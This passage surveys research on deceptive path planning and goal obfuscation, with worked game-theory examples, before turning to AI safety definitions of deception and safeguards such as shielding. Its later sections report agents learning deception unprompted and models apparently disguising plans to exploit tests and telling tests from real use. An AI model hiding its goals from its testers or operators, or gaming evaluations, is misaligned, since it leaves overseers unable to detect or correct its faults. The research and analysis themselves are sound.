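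Masters, Michael Kirley and Wally Smith developed the observer further in *Extended Goal Recognition* (2021). As Cao and colleagues describe it, the paper examines how factors such as perception and memory affect how easily an observer is deceived. Both can change which feints work. A guard with a good memory can rule out a decoy that the convoy has already passed, while one who missed the first half of the journey won't be misled by a feint that ended before they started watching.

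An observer can have all these abilities and still not consider whether the agent took a detour to mislead it. To consider that possibility, the observer has to account for what the agent would gain from the deception.

### What a feint is worth against an observer who reasons

A small game shows how much this changes. An agent has one of two goals, each equally likely. It first moves towards either its real goal or the decoy, and moving towards the decoy lowers its payoff by *c*. The observer sees the move and guards one goal. The agent gains 1 if its real goal is unguarded.

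| Agent's first move | Observer guards the goal it moved towards | Observer guards the other goal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the real goal | 0 | 1 |
| Towards the decoy | 1 − *c* | −*c* |

A naive observer always guards the goal the agent moves towards. The agent therefore feints every time and gets 1 − *c*.

An observer who knows this will guard the other goal, and the agent should then stop feinting. Neither player can settle on a predictable choice, so both have to randomise. Suppose the observer trusts the movement with probability *q*. An honest move earns the agent 1 − *q* on average, and a feint earns *q* − *c*. The agent is willing to mix the two only if they earn the same:

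1 − *q* = *q* − *c*, so *q* = (1 + *c*) / 2

The observer will randomize only if the movement is equally likely to be honest or false, so the agent must feint half the time. The agent's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 1 − *q*, or (1 − *c*) / 2.

If *c* is 0.2, the agent gets 0.8 against the naive observer. The observer who reasons trusts the movement 60 per cent of the time, and the agent gets only 0.4. If the observer saw nothing and had to guess, the agent would get 0.5 without feinting. Feinting lowers the agent's score by an average of 0.1, but it keeps the reasoning observer from doing any better than guessing.

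Feints in this game can therefore hide the information that movement would otherwise give away, but they can't make the wrong goal more probable to an observer who knows how often the agent feints. Hespanha's defender faced the same limit.

Raising *c*, the penalty for feinting, doesn't make feints rarer as long as *c* stays below 1. The agent still feints half the time, because that keeps the observer undecided. The observer responds to a higher *c* by trusting the movement more. If *c* is 0.6, the observer trusts the movement 80 per cent of the time and the agent's expected payoff is 0.2.

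The agent doesn't have to toss a coin either. It could set out towards the same goal on every journey, whichever goal is real. This is a feint on half of its journeys, and its average payoff is again (1 − *c*) / 2.

### A game played along the whole route

On a real map, an agent makes many moves and the observer can respond to each one. *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between an attacker (the agent) and a defender (the observer). Each time the agent takes a road, the observer sees which one and sends guards to one of two goals. A longer road gives the observer time to send more guards. Once sent, guards can't move again. The agent tries to meet as few guards as possible at its real goal.

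The agent's real goal is its *type*, which only the agent knows. Both players know the map, the two goals and the prior probability of each. After every move, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, based on how likely an agent of each type would be to make that move under a strategy that may include feints. Earlier observers instead considered how efficient the route would be for each goal.

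The solution is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, and the observer acts optimally given its current beliefs, which must follow from the agent's actual strategy. Finding such an equilibrium is usually slow because the strategies and beliefs all depend on one another and the agent can take infinitely many routes. Rostobaya and colleagues avoided the search by starting from a simple rule for the observer and constructing an agent strategy that makes the rule rational.

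The rule tracks how close the agent has come to the goal with the higher prior. At each step, the observer guards that goal with this probability:

new progress towards the likelier goal / length of the road just taken

Only getting closer than ever before counts as new progress. Otherwise, the observer guards the other goal.

Suppose the embassy is the likelier goal and is 10 kilometres away. If the convoy's first road is 2 kilometres long and brings it 1 kilometre closer, the observer guards the embassy with probability ½. If a later road leads away from the embassy, the observer guards the hospital. By the time the convoy reaches the embassy, its new progress adds up to 10 kilometres whatever route it takes, so it can expect 10 units of guards there. A detour neither helps nor hurts the convoy, because the observer spends the extra time guarding the hospital.

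A convoy bound for the hospital can gain. The guards it meets there add up to:

length of its route − progress it makes towards the embassy

If the hospital is also 10 kilometres away and the roads to the hospital and the embassy share their first 6 kilometres, the direct route meets 10 − 6 = 4 units of guards. Visiting the embassy first would be worse, because the observer would know the real goal as soon as the convoy left the embassy and would guard the hospital for the remaining 8 kilometres. The decoy-first strategy of 2017 would therefore meet twice as many guards as the direct route.

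With priors of 0.6 for the embassy and 0.4 for the hospital, the convoy meets 7.6 units of guards on average. An observer who knew the real goal would have 10 units waiting, so not knowing it reduces the guards the convoy meets by 24 per cent. Rostobaya and colleagues call this percentage reduction the *value of information* and use it to measure how effective deception is in a given place.

### Why the observer can't exploit the agent

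The rule is rational only if the agent keeps the observer undecided whenever the rule requires the observer to randomise. In this equilibrium, the observer's choice of which goal to guard doesn't affect the agent's next move, so its best choice is always the goal that is currently more probable. The observer can justify a random choice only when both goals have a probability of 0.5.

An agent bound for the likelier goal makes the two goals look equally likely by sometimes following the route to the other goal for longer. It does this with a probability equal to the lower prior divided by the higher one, which is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. Out of ten journeys, six are to the embassy and four to the hospital. Two of the six turn off early for the embassy, and the other four stay on the route used by the four bound for the hospital. An observer who sees a convoy on this shared route is then right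 to consider the two goals equally likely.

Rostobaya and colleagues first tested the strategies on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and priors of 0.6 and 0.4. The equilibrium observer placed an average of 11.4 units at the real goal, and an observer that used the naive posterior and guarded the more probable goal placed 11. The naive observer placed far fewer units than the equilibrium observer when the agent wanted the likelier goal (8.3 instead of 15), but far more when the agent wanted the other one (15 instead of 6). This comparison favors the naive observer because the agent was still playing its equilibrium strategy. An agent that knew it faced a naive observer could look for a route that exploited it.

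They also generated 200 maps at each of several obstacle densities, from open ground to 40 per cent. Exaggerated and ambiguous routes, planned in the manner of Dragan and colleagues, did worse than the equilibrium routes against the equilibrium observer. Ambiguity did better than exaggeration, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found with people. This fits the two-goal game, because exaggeration works only if the observer takes the movement at face value, and the equilibrium observer doesn't.

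The value of deception depended heavily on the map. Adding obstacles lowered it on average but also made it vary more. Obstacles helped the agent when they kept the routes to the two goals together, but left it little chance to hide its goal when they made the routes split early. On open ground, the naive observer made the same choices as the equilibrium observer, so more sophisticated reasoning would not have helped it.

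The construction works on any map where the agent can reach both goals from everywhere, but it covers only two goals and deterministic moves. It also requires both players to know the priors. A guard who wrongly thinks the embassy is the likelier destination would send too many guards there even when following the rule correctly.

### When one side misunderstands the game

In a Bayesian game, both players know the possibilities, even if only one knows which is true. A *hypergame* lets one player be wrong about the game itself while the other knows about the mistake. *Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eight positions. (This is Abhishek Kulkarni, not the Anagha Kulkarni who developed *k*-ambiguous plans.) One player has to reach position 5, but the opponent thinks the target is position 2. At position 4, the opponent could prevent a loss by moving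 to position 3, but moves to 5 because it looks safe. The first player can force a win from four positions, compared with three if the opponent knew the real target. If the opponent also chooses at random among moves that look equally good, the first player eventually wins from every position the game can reach. The deception has to be *stealthy*. Until the win is certain, the first player makes only moves that would be sensible in the opponent's mistaken version of the game, because any other move would reveal the mistake.

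In *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and colleagues, 2020), the defender knows that some positions, such as machines on a network, are traps, but the attacker doesn't. The defender wins by stopping the attack or by luring the attacker into a trap first. Choosing where to put the traps is hard because there are so many combinations, such as 3,003 for five traps among 15 positions. The planner solves the game for one trap at a time and combines the results, which is much faster but may miss the best arrangement.

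### Observers who change the map

An observer that can block a road needs to choose the right one, but it doesn't need to be certain of the agent's goal. Suppose a convoy is heading for the embassy, the only other possible goal is the airport, and the observer can block either a bridge or a tunnel. The table shows how long the journey would be in each case.

| Observer's choice | Journey to the embassy | Journey to the airport |
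|---|---|---|
| Block the bridge | 16 km | 10 km |
| Block the tunnel | 10 km | 18 km |

If the observer gives the embassy a probability *p*, it expects the convoy to travel 10 + 6*p* kilometres if it blocks the bridge and 18 − 8*p* if it blocks the tunnel. It therefore blocks the tunnel as long as *p* is below 0.57. The convoy can let the embassy become the more probable goal and still find the bridge open, provided *p* stays below that threshold. Masters and Sardina would call such a step truthful, but the observer still blocks the wrong route. Reducing *p* from, say, 0.5 to 0.1 would gain the convoy nothing, because the observer would block the tunnel in either case.

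In one version of the planner that Suttle and colleagues designed, the penalty is the length of the journey the agent would actually face, which here is 10 kilometres when *p* is below 0.57 and 16 when it is above. In the other version, the penalty is the length of the journey the observer *expects* to cause. This is lowest when *p* is 0.57, where both of the observer's choices give an expected journey of 13.4 kilometres, so the observer has no reason to prefer either. Suttle and colleagues relate the first penalty to exaggeration and the second to ambiguity. The second is riskier here, because a slight error in estimating the observer's belief could leave the convoy with the 16-kilometre journey.

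Suttle and colleagues compared both versions with a conservative planner, which isn't designed to influence the observer and plans for the worst obstacle. That planner must track whether each obstacle is present, absent or still unknown, so its computation doubles with each additional place the observer could block. Ten such places multiply it by 1,024, whereas the deceptive planner's computation grows in proportion to the number of places. When set to favour deception strongly, the deceptive planner produced roughly the same routes as the conservative one.

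The critical period, in which the deceptive routes had their clearest advantage, ran from step 1 to step 5 on one grid and from step 19 to step 30 on the other.

This observer strategically chooses the obstacle that would do the most damage given its current beliefs, but it does not consider whether the agent created those beliefs on purpose. Suttle and colleagues describe their approach as a middle ground between the naive observer and a full game, and it is much easier to compute than most equilibria.

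An observer that controls the environment can also deceive. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a thief in a showroom with automatic doors. The thief believes that one door in each room opens at random, but a hidden defender chooses which door opens, trying to lead the thief into a trap. The defender expects the thief to prefer good moves but to make some mistakes, so it can respond if the thief leaves the best route.

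The defender has to stop before the thief becomes suspicious. If the thief waits in a room with three doors, the chance that the same door opens four times in a row at random is only 1 in 27. Cates and colleagues therefore limit the defender to a fixed number of steps, few enough that the thief is unlikely to notice. The planner includes the number of steps left in the state of an MDP. If it can't reach a trap in time, it tries to leave the thief somewhere with little to steal. They proved that a defender who follows the best such policy never increases the thief's expected reward.

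### Observers who learn between journeys

A convoy that makes repeated trips has another problem, because the observer finds out afterwards where it went. Cao and colleagues studied this with an observer built from a recurrent neural network, which reads a route point by point and keeps a summary of what it has read. They first trained it on shortest routes, then let it watch 400 journeys, known as episodes, on a map with five possible goals. Each journey had four stages:

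1. The observer saw the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route and gave each goal a probability.
2. The agent completed the journey and received those probabilities.
3. The observer learned the real goal, saw the whole route and updated its network once.
4. An agent that could learn updated its policy.

Cao and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, on maps of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares. The ambiguity model and DEAM, which don't adapt to the observer, gradually became ineffective at deceiving it. The ambiguity model did fairly well at first because the observer had been trained only on direct routes, but by the last journey the observer recognised the agent's goal early in the route.

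An agent that updates its policy after each journey learns to mislead the observer it has just faced, but by the next journey that observer has learned from the previous route. Cao and colleagues found that such an agent also became less effective at deception over time, and that its routes stayed close to one another.

*Deceptive Meta Planning* adds a slower kind of learning. After every second journey, the program checks how well the updated policy performs against the updated observer. It then changes the starting policy so that the next few updates will lead to a better result. The agent earns a bonus for reaching its real goal, but the bonus shrinks as the observer becomes more confident of that goal. If the full bonus is 100 points and the observer gives the real goal a probability of 0.7, the agent gets 30. A penalty also encourages the agent to keep all five goals equally probable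 to the observer.

Throughout the 400 journeys, the observer assigned a lower probability to the real goal with this agent than with any other method. The agent's routes were more varied and slightly longer. When the program changed the starting policy after every journey instead of every second one, the agent did about as badly as the one that only reacted. Waiting too many journeys between changes also hurt, because the agent adapted too late.

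Cao and colleagues then added pirates who pursued the agent as Lewis and Miller's had. They tested the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 journeys, running 100 trials with each combination. Whichever method the agent used, the pirates caught it more often as the observer learned. Agents using the new method were caught least often at each stage, and their capture rate rose most slowly, so the method delayed the observer's success without preventing it.

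The method's proof doesn't fully explain these results. In the proof, the agent can anticipate the observer because of a term that describes how changing the route would alter the observer's next update. Calculating that term requires second-order derivatives, but the experiments' code omits second-order terms to save time. The full calculation would also require access to the inside of the observer's network, which the agent never has.

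The agent also received the observer's probabilities after each trip, an advantage a real convoy would rarely have. The paper is unclear about how often the real goal changed. In one place it describes a new random goal for each journey, and in another a random choice at the beginning of the experiment. If the goal stayed the same for all 400 journeys, an observer could learn the destination without considering the route.

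None of the competing methods randomised its routes as the Bayesian game recommends. If the goal changes between journeys, an agent with a well-chosen random mixture of routes doesn't need to anticipate the observer, because even an observer that has learned the mixture perfectly can't tell from it which goal is real on a given journey. A test against such an agent would show whether learning to anticipate the observer does better than fixed but random behaviour.

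### Noticing deception without understanding it

In 2024, Alon and colleagues proposed an anomaly detector for an observer whose opponent reasons more deeply than the observer does. They tested it in bargaining and matrix games, not path planning. In the bargaining game, a sender receives 1 unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round.

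The receiver knows of two kinds of sender. Some make random offers, and selfish ones try to keep as much as they can but raise their offers after a refusal. Refusing a random sender doesn't change its next offer, so the receiver accepts whatever it proposes. A deceptive sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer that a selfish sender would be unlikely to make, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random. It then offers very little for the rest of the game. When the receiver had no detector, the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, and the receiver never stopped believing that the offers were random.

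The detector simulates each kind of sender the receiver knows about and compares the simulations with the actual game in two ways:

- **Pattern:** it compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repeated low offers compress much better than random ones.
- **Reward:** it checks whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range it would expect from that kind of sender.

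If the offers fail either check for a kind of sender, the detector rules that kind out permanently. Once it has ruled out every kind, the receiver refuses all further offers. Refusing costs the receiver money too, but a sender who triggers the detector earns nothing more.

In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the deceptive sender knew exactly how the detector worked. It still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and give away more to avoid triggering the alarm. This reduced what it could gain by deception. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

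False alarms are the main drawback. With strict settings, the detector often flagged a random sender as a deceiver, and the receiver lost money by refusing harmless offers. Some settings that limited the deceiver also cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. No setting was best against every kind of sender, so the receiver would need some idea of how common deceivers are before choosing a setting.

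A guard could apply the same method to routes by simulating ordinary journeys to each destination and raising the alarm when a convoy's route fits none of them. Unlike the recogniser that only lowers its confidence, the guard would respond by protecting every destination or stopping the convoy. To avoid the alarm, a deceptive convoy would have to keep its detours within the range of ordinary driving, which would rule out the longest ones. The guard would also stop some honest drivers who were lost.

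## Why goal hiding was presented as a tool, and when it is a hazard

In most of the examples so far, the agent has a good reason to hide its goal and the observer means harm. Researchers chose such examples to justify their work. People who study AI safety start from a different case, in which the observer is a user, developer or tester whom the system misleads.

### The uses researchers had in mind

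When Masters and Sardina introduced the convoy in 2017, they wrote that people who advocate deception sometimes prefer to call it "privacy protection". They cited Keren and colleagues' private plans as an instance, then put the same phrase in brackets in their own example. Some of their other reasons for studying deception had little to do with privacy, such as that robots that deal with people may sometimes need to deceive them, and that game characters that lie and cheat are more fun to play against.

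Liu and colleagues gave the examples of a commander concealing the purpose of troop movements and a crime writer trying not to give away the ending. Savas and colleagues suggested that a delivery drone could protect itself from attack by misleading hostile observers about its destination. Cao and colleagues' first example was trucks that carry cash through a city. They also mentioned military operations, where an opponent can study troop movements for a long time, so they considered an observer that learns.

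"Privacy" describes only part of this work. Liu and colleagues put "privacy-preserving" in their title, but explained that a theory of strategic deception had motivated them more than privacy itself. An agent that withholds its destination is protecting its privacy in the ordinary sense, but one that heads for a decoy is also giving the observer false information, which "privacy" doesn't usually cover.

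Some of the papers name their funders in the acknowledgements. The Australian Research Council supported Masters and Sardina, and gave Liu's team a grant for "A Computational Theory of Strategic Deception". Kulkarni and colleagues, who looked for plans that inform a friend while confusing an enemy, thanked the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, NASA and JP Morgan. China's National Science and Technology Major Project and the Beijing Natural Science Foundation funded Cao's team. These grants show that defence bodies, governments and a bank were interested in the research, but not that any of them has used the planners.

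### Deception as part of a military plan

Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021) made the military case most directly, in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that deception is almost universal in warfare and can reduce casualties, yet is missing from the standard models of commanders and pilots in the simulations that armed forces use to study tactics. Benke and Papasimeon worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

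They also criticise planners such as Masters and Sardina's, Kulkarni's and Liu's for treating deception as an end in itself. Those planners succeed if the observer's goal recognition gets worse. A commander wants the enemy to *do* something as a result, so Benke and colleagues start from the desired reaction and work backwards. Their process follows the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which began as a model of how fighter pilots make decisions. In the "orient" phase, the agent takes three steps:

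1. It pretends that the opponent is cooperative, and finds the opponent behaviours that would let it reach its goal.
2. It works out what the opponent would have to believe to behave that way.
3. It looks for uncertainties and biases that it could exploit to create those beliefs.

It would help the convoy if the assassin waited at the airport. He would do so if he believed the convoy was going there, and the planners could exploit his assumption that drivers take short routes. Benke and colleagues call such opportunities *deceptive affordances*, which they define as properties of an object, agent or environment that permit deceptive actions, meaning actions that the agent expects to create a false belief.

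They hoped automated planning would discover deceptions that no expert had supplied, and they wanted military experts to be able to follow the reasons for each one. They were writing a position paper and had not yet built or tested the system.

Benke and colleagues acknowledge that a deception's drawbacks for the agent can outweigh its benefits. They expect their process to handle this, because the agent will naturally choose a plan without such a deception if one achieves its goal. But if misleading someone has no drawbacks for the agent, it has no reason to prefer an honest plan.

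### The case for goal hiding

An agent that moves efficiently reveals its destination to anyone watching, including people who have no right to know it. A passenger in a convoy has no duty to tell an assassin where they are going, nor does the driver of a cash truck have to tell a robber. A false trail that keeps attackers away from their targets may also prevent violence.

The user stays in control. In Savas and colleagues' planner, for example, the user sets the real goal and the type of deception, and the planner prioritizes reaching the goal over deceiving the observer. The deception misleads the observer about the task but leaves the task unchanged.

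Defenders also need to know how deception works. In *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, Fritzen, Forney and colleagues argue that autonomous systems must be aware of possible deception and plan around it. They mention phishing messages that fake urgency. Three of the paper's co-authors are from the US Army's research laboratory. Roff argued in an *IEEE Spectrum* article, also called *AI Deception*, that people must understand what kinds of deception an AI agent may learn on its own before they can propose technical defences. The same knowledge often helps both deceivers and defenders, as Masters and Sardina's radius does.

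Deception can even benefit the person it deceives. Liu's team cited Shim and Arkin's *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013) for this view, and Masters and Sardina cited it when they discussed robots that deal with people, some of them vulnerable. Isaac and Bridewell went further in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017), arguing that robots must be able to tell the kinds of white lies people tell one another to fit into human society, and that a statement's motive deserves more moral scrutiny than its literal truth.

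Readers of crime novels want the author to hide the ending, and players enjoy an opponent who feints, so the people deceived benefit from the deception. An assassin gains nothing from being in the wrong place, so misleading one to protect a convoy needs a different defence, which is that the assassin's plans deserve no protection.

### How safety researchers define deception

Park and colleagues (2023), in their survey *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. The definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own, because it is hard to say whether such systems do. It also excludes accidental errors.

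Researchers who study animals have a similar difficulty. As *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) explains, a definition that requires intention implies that animals without advanced cognitive abilities can't deceive, although deception seems widespread among animals. The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered an account based instead on whether a signal benefits its sender at the receiver's expense.

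Ward and colleagues took another approach in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They kept belief and intention but defined both through behaviour, so that a program can check for them. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. One agent deceives another about a statement if:

- the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision,
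- the target falsely believes the statement, and
- the deceiver does not believe it.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the statement to be false. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose another policy if that outcome were certain to happen anyway.

They illustrate this with a war game. An army, which is strong in 90 per cent of games and weak in the rest, either defends its position or retreats. The enemy sees this choice, but not the army's strength, and then decides whether to attack. It wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

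A weak army that retreats honestly gets 1 point, because the enemy attacks. If it defends, the enemy holds back and the army gets 2. The best policy is therefore always to defend, and this policy meets all three conditions when the army is weak. The army would retreat if it knew that the enemy would hold back either way, so it defends to influence the enemy. The enemy acts as though the army were strong, and the army doesn't believe that it is strong.

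Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by what it does to the listener:

regret = listener's reward when acting on its prior beliefs − listener's reward after the interaction

Their printed formula reverses the two terms, but their explanation makes the intended order clear. The speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, neutral if it is zero, and altruistic if it is negative. The reward can represent task success, the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, or both. The definition covers omissions and misleading truths as well as lies. A false statement can count as altruistic if it leads the listener to a better decision.

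To test whether the measure matches human judgment, they asked 50 people to rate conversations involving a house sale, a nutritionist's advice and small talk between colleagues. In the house sale, the ratings correlated at 0.67 with the damage to the listener's beliefs, but only at 0.34 with the loss of task reward. Damage to beliefs was also the better predictor in the other two settings. A combination of the two did best, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70, although it had the advantage of being fitted to data by regression. GPT-4's judgments never correlated with people's above 0.19.

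### A hidden goal without a false belief

Suppose the embassy and the airport are the only possible destinations. The convoy is bound for the embassy but takes a road midway between the two, so the assassin gives each a probability of 0.5 and knows that he is uncertain. The convoy has hidden its goal, but it is less clear that it has deceived anyone.

Planning researchers disagree about whether this case is deception. Masters and Sardina count it as deceptive and Kim and colleagues call it equivocal deception, but Price and colleagues don't consider it deception. Park's definition also excludes it, because the assassin hasn't formed a false belief.

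Under Ward's definition, whether the assassin has a false belief depends on what he does next. If he waits for more information, he isn't acting as though he had observed either destination, so he has no false belief. But suppose he has to leave at once, tosses a coin and goes to the airport. He would have done the same if he had observed that the convoy was going there, and he would have gone to the embassy if he had observed that it wasn't. Under the definition, he therefore falsely believes that the convoy is going to the airport, even though he gives it only an even chance.

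Whether the convoy's movement is deceptive also depends on its alternative routes. If the midway road is a detour, the convoy takes it only because of the assassin, so it intends to influence him. If the road is also the shortest way to the embassy, the convoy would take it anyway, so the movement does not meet the condition of intent and is not deceptive.

Abdulhai's measure depends on what the assassin believed beforehand. In the table, he earns 1 for going to the embassy and 0 for going to the airport. In each row, the convoy's route leaves his belief at 50/50, and he tosses a coin.

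| Prior probability of the embassy | Reward without watching | Reward after watching | Regret | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Altruistic |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Neutral |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Deceptive |

The term "altruistic" suits a seller and a buyer better than it suits enemies. With equal priors, it would also apply to a convoy that drove straight to the embassy, because the convoy would lead the assassin to his victim.

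Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Ward's test for intent compares the deception with an alternative policy, such as an honest one, while Abdulhai's measure compares it with no communication at all. The two can differ even on the war game, where the army is usually strong, so an enemy who saw nothing would hold back anyway. When a weak army pretends to be strong, the enemy therefore loses no reward and the task regret is zero, although the deception meets every condition of Ward's definition.

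Alon and colleagues chose a third comparison for their bargaining game, which is what the victim would have done if it could see through the bluff. By that standard, a convoy does harm by feinting towards the airport, but not by taking the midway road whichever goal is real, because then there is no bluff to see through.

All these verdicts also depend on how much the observer trusts what it sees. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) assumes a listener who takes each stated fact to be true with a probability close to 1, much like the naive observer in path planning.

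### Deception that nobody asked for

The convoy's planners know where it is going, but the people who train an AI system may not know what goal it has learned, and they rely heavily on its behaviour to find out. If the system can act in ways that mislead them about its goal, good test results are no longer strong evidence that it is safe, because a dangerous system could get the best results.

Agents can learn to deceive without being asked to. In the war game, an army earns points for surviving and choosing suitable actions, not for creating false beliefs, yet the army that Sahbane and colleagues trained without any safeguard learned to deceive. Alon's fruit buyers also misled the seller without any separate reward for doing so. Park and colleagues focus on this kind of learned deception, and argue that debates over the word "deception" will be little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs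 and undermine trust across society.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* describes deception as a risk that researchers have demonstrated in language models, AI agents and frontier systems. It also claims that systems with enough capability and incentive will inevitably deceive when outside conditions trigger it. This second claim is much stronger than a list of demonstrations can support.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. More than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided its preparation, according to CADE's news item *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The report describes growing experimental evidence of models that can tell a test from real use, and of models that exploit flaws in a test and learn to disguise their plans to do so. Disguising these plans closely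 resembles goal obfuscation, with the tester as the observer. But the report concludes that there is still too little evidence to determine whether such abilities would lead to a loss of human control.

### What separates the two views

The mathematics contains no term for who is watching. A path that keeps an assassin undecided would do the same to a police officer or a safety tester who reasoned in the same way. The two views differ mainly in the cases they have in mind:

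| Case | Observer | Who chose the goal | Source of the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP convoy | An assassin | The user | The user asked for it |
| Ornik and Topcu's bank robbers | The police | The user | The user asked for it |
| Alon's fruit buyers | A seller | The designers | It followed from the conflict over price |
| A model that disguises a plan to cheat a test | Its testers | Possibly nobody | It emerged in training |

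Goal hiding can do harm even when the user controls the planner. The robbers' planner follows their instructions perfectly, and the bank is still harmed. Unrequested deception also doesn't always mean a loss of control. The fruit buyers' designers built the simulation to study such deception and could inspect every belief in it.

The last case is the most worrying because it misleads the people responsible for correcting the system, and hiding the goal from them also hides the fault. The line between tool and hazard doesn't neatly separate two fields of research, however, because some work in control theory makes the observer the agent's own supervisor.

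An agent can hide its goal from an enemy without hiding it from everyone. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner treats confusing enemies and being clear to friends as separate requirements, and an operator could take the friend's place. But they point out that the agent may have to be deliberately less clear to its friends to confuse its enemies more. An operator who relied on watching the agent would then be less able to supervise it.

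### Safeguards

In the planning papers cited here, Masters and Sardina and the teams of Kulkarni, Liu, Benke, Savas and Cao say little about misuse and propose no safeguards against it. Liu's and Savas's teams obtained ethical approval for their studies with people, but such approval protects the participants and does not restrict who may use the planner. The limits these researchers discuss concern performance, such as a naive observer, an uncertain model of that observer or unrealistically simple maps.

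In an ethics statement, Abdulhai and colleagues warn that their definitions could be dangerous in targeted advertising, recommendation systems and dialogue systems, and they discourage malicious use. They hope developers will use the measure to detect deception or to penalise it in training. But a developer who rewarded regret instead of penalising it would train an agent to deceive. The US Air Force's research office helped to fund this work, as well as Kulkarni's earlier work.

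Sahbane and colleagues tested two technical safeguards. With one, *path-specific objectives*, the training program removes the agent's influence on the other player's decision, so the agent gains nothing by misleading that player. The army in the war game then learned to be honest. But in another game, an agent could earn points only by helping a listener guess a number or, occasionally, by misleading the listener, so it learned nothing when its influence was removed.

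The other safeguard, *shielding*, requires a starting policy that the designer knows to be honest. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks it against the three conditions in every possible situation and adopts it only if it never deceives. This produced the best honest policy in both games, but each game lasted a single step, and checking every situation may be impossible in a realistic task.

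A shield applied to everyone the convoy might meet would block the feint that protects the passenger. But the check requires the designer to name the target of the deception, so in principle the designer could stop an agent from deceiving its operator while still allowing it to deceive an assassin. Sahbane and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the agent could tell the operator from the assassin.
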